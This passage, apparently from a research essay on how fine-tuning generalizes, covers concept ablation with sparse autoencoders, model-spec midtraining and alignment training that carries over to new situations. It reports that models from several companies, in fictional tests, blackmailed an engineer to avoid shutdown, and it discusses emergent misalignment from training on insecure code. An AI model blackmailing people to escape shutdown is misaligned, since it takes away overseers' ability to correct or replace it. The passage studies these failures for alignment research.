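Larger models might therefore generalize harmful behavior more widely because they represent abstract similarities more strongly. A small model may place insecure code near other code and far from a question about power. If a larger model gives more weight to what harmful acts have in common, it would place insecure code and the question closer together, and training on one would affect the other more. The results on format limit this explanation, since the difference between code and conversation still mattered a great deal at 32 billion parameters. Measuring these distances across a wide range of model sizes would test the explanation directly.

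### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

If developers can identify the unintended feature, they can stop fine-tuning from using it. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues) uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions for unwanted concepts, then removes them from the activations during training. In the two-feature model of fine-tuning, this sets the length of the unintended activation difference, b, to zero, so the weight on that feature, β, never grows. The model then has to fit the labels using only the intended feature, even if the training data contains no conflict cases.

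They tested the method on two tasks. In one, gender predicted the training labels by accident, and the method completely removed the model's reliance on gender. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to learn to answer only one. The method worked for 12 of 16 combinations. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, later work by the same group reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. The method requires a sparse autoencoder for each model and a person to interpret the directions.

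The method is harder to apply to a rater's approval, because truth and approval agree so often that their directions are likely to overlap. If the cosine between them were 0.8, removing the approval direction would leave the truth direction with 60% of its length. The approval direction is also hard to recognize if it looks like truth on every example that people can check.

### Training that carries over

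Developers can also change what a model represents before fine-tuning begins. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning on synthetic documents that discuss a *model spec*, a statement of how the model should behave. The fine-tuning data was compatible with both sets of values, so two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which spec their documents had described. Pretraining seeds had a similar effect in the experiments with maps of cities, but here researchers chose the outcome.

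In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for alignment training that carries over to very different situations. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training older Claude models directly on similar dilemmas improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut the models' misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants the model to act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

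The difference makes sense if the dilemmas were ambiguous training data. They fit the rule "act ethically", but they also fit "behave well when a story offers a chance to blackmail someone". A model that gives advice isn't facing the temptation itself, so the narrower rule doesn't apply and ethical reasoning explains the training examples better.

Training directly on the dilemmas has a limited effect, whereas in emergent misalignment a narrow dataset has broad effects. These results are compatible because a chat model already gives harmless answers to most questions, so it learns little from good examples except in the situations where it still goes wrong. Harmful examples all differ from its usual behaviour, so training on them favours strengthening a general feature that explains them all.
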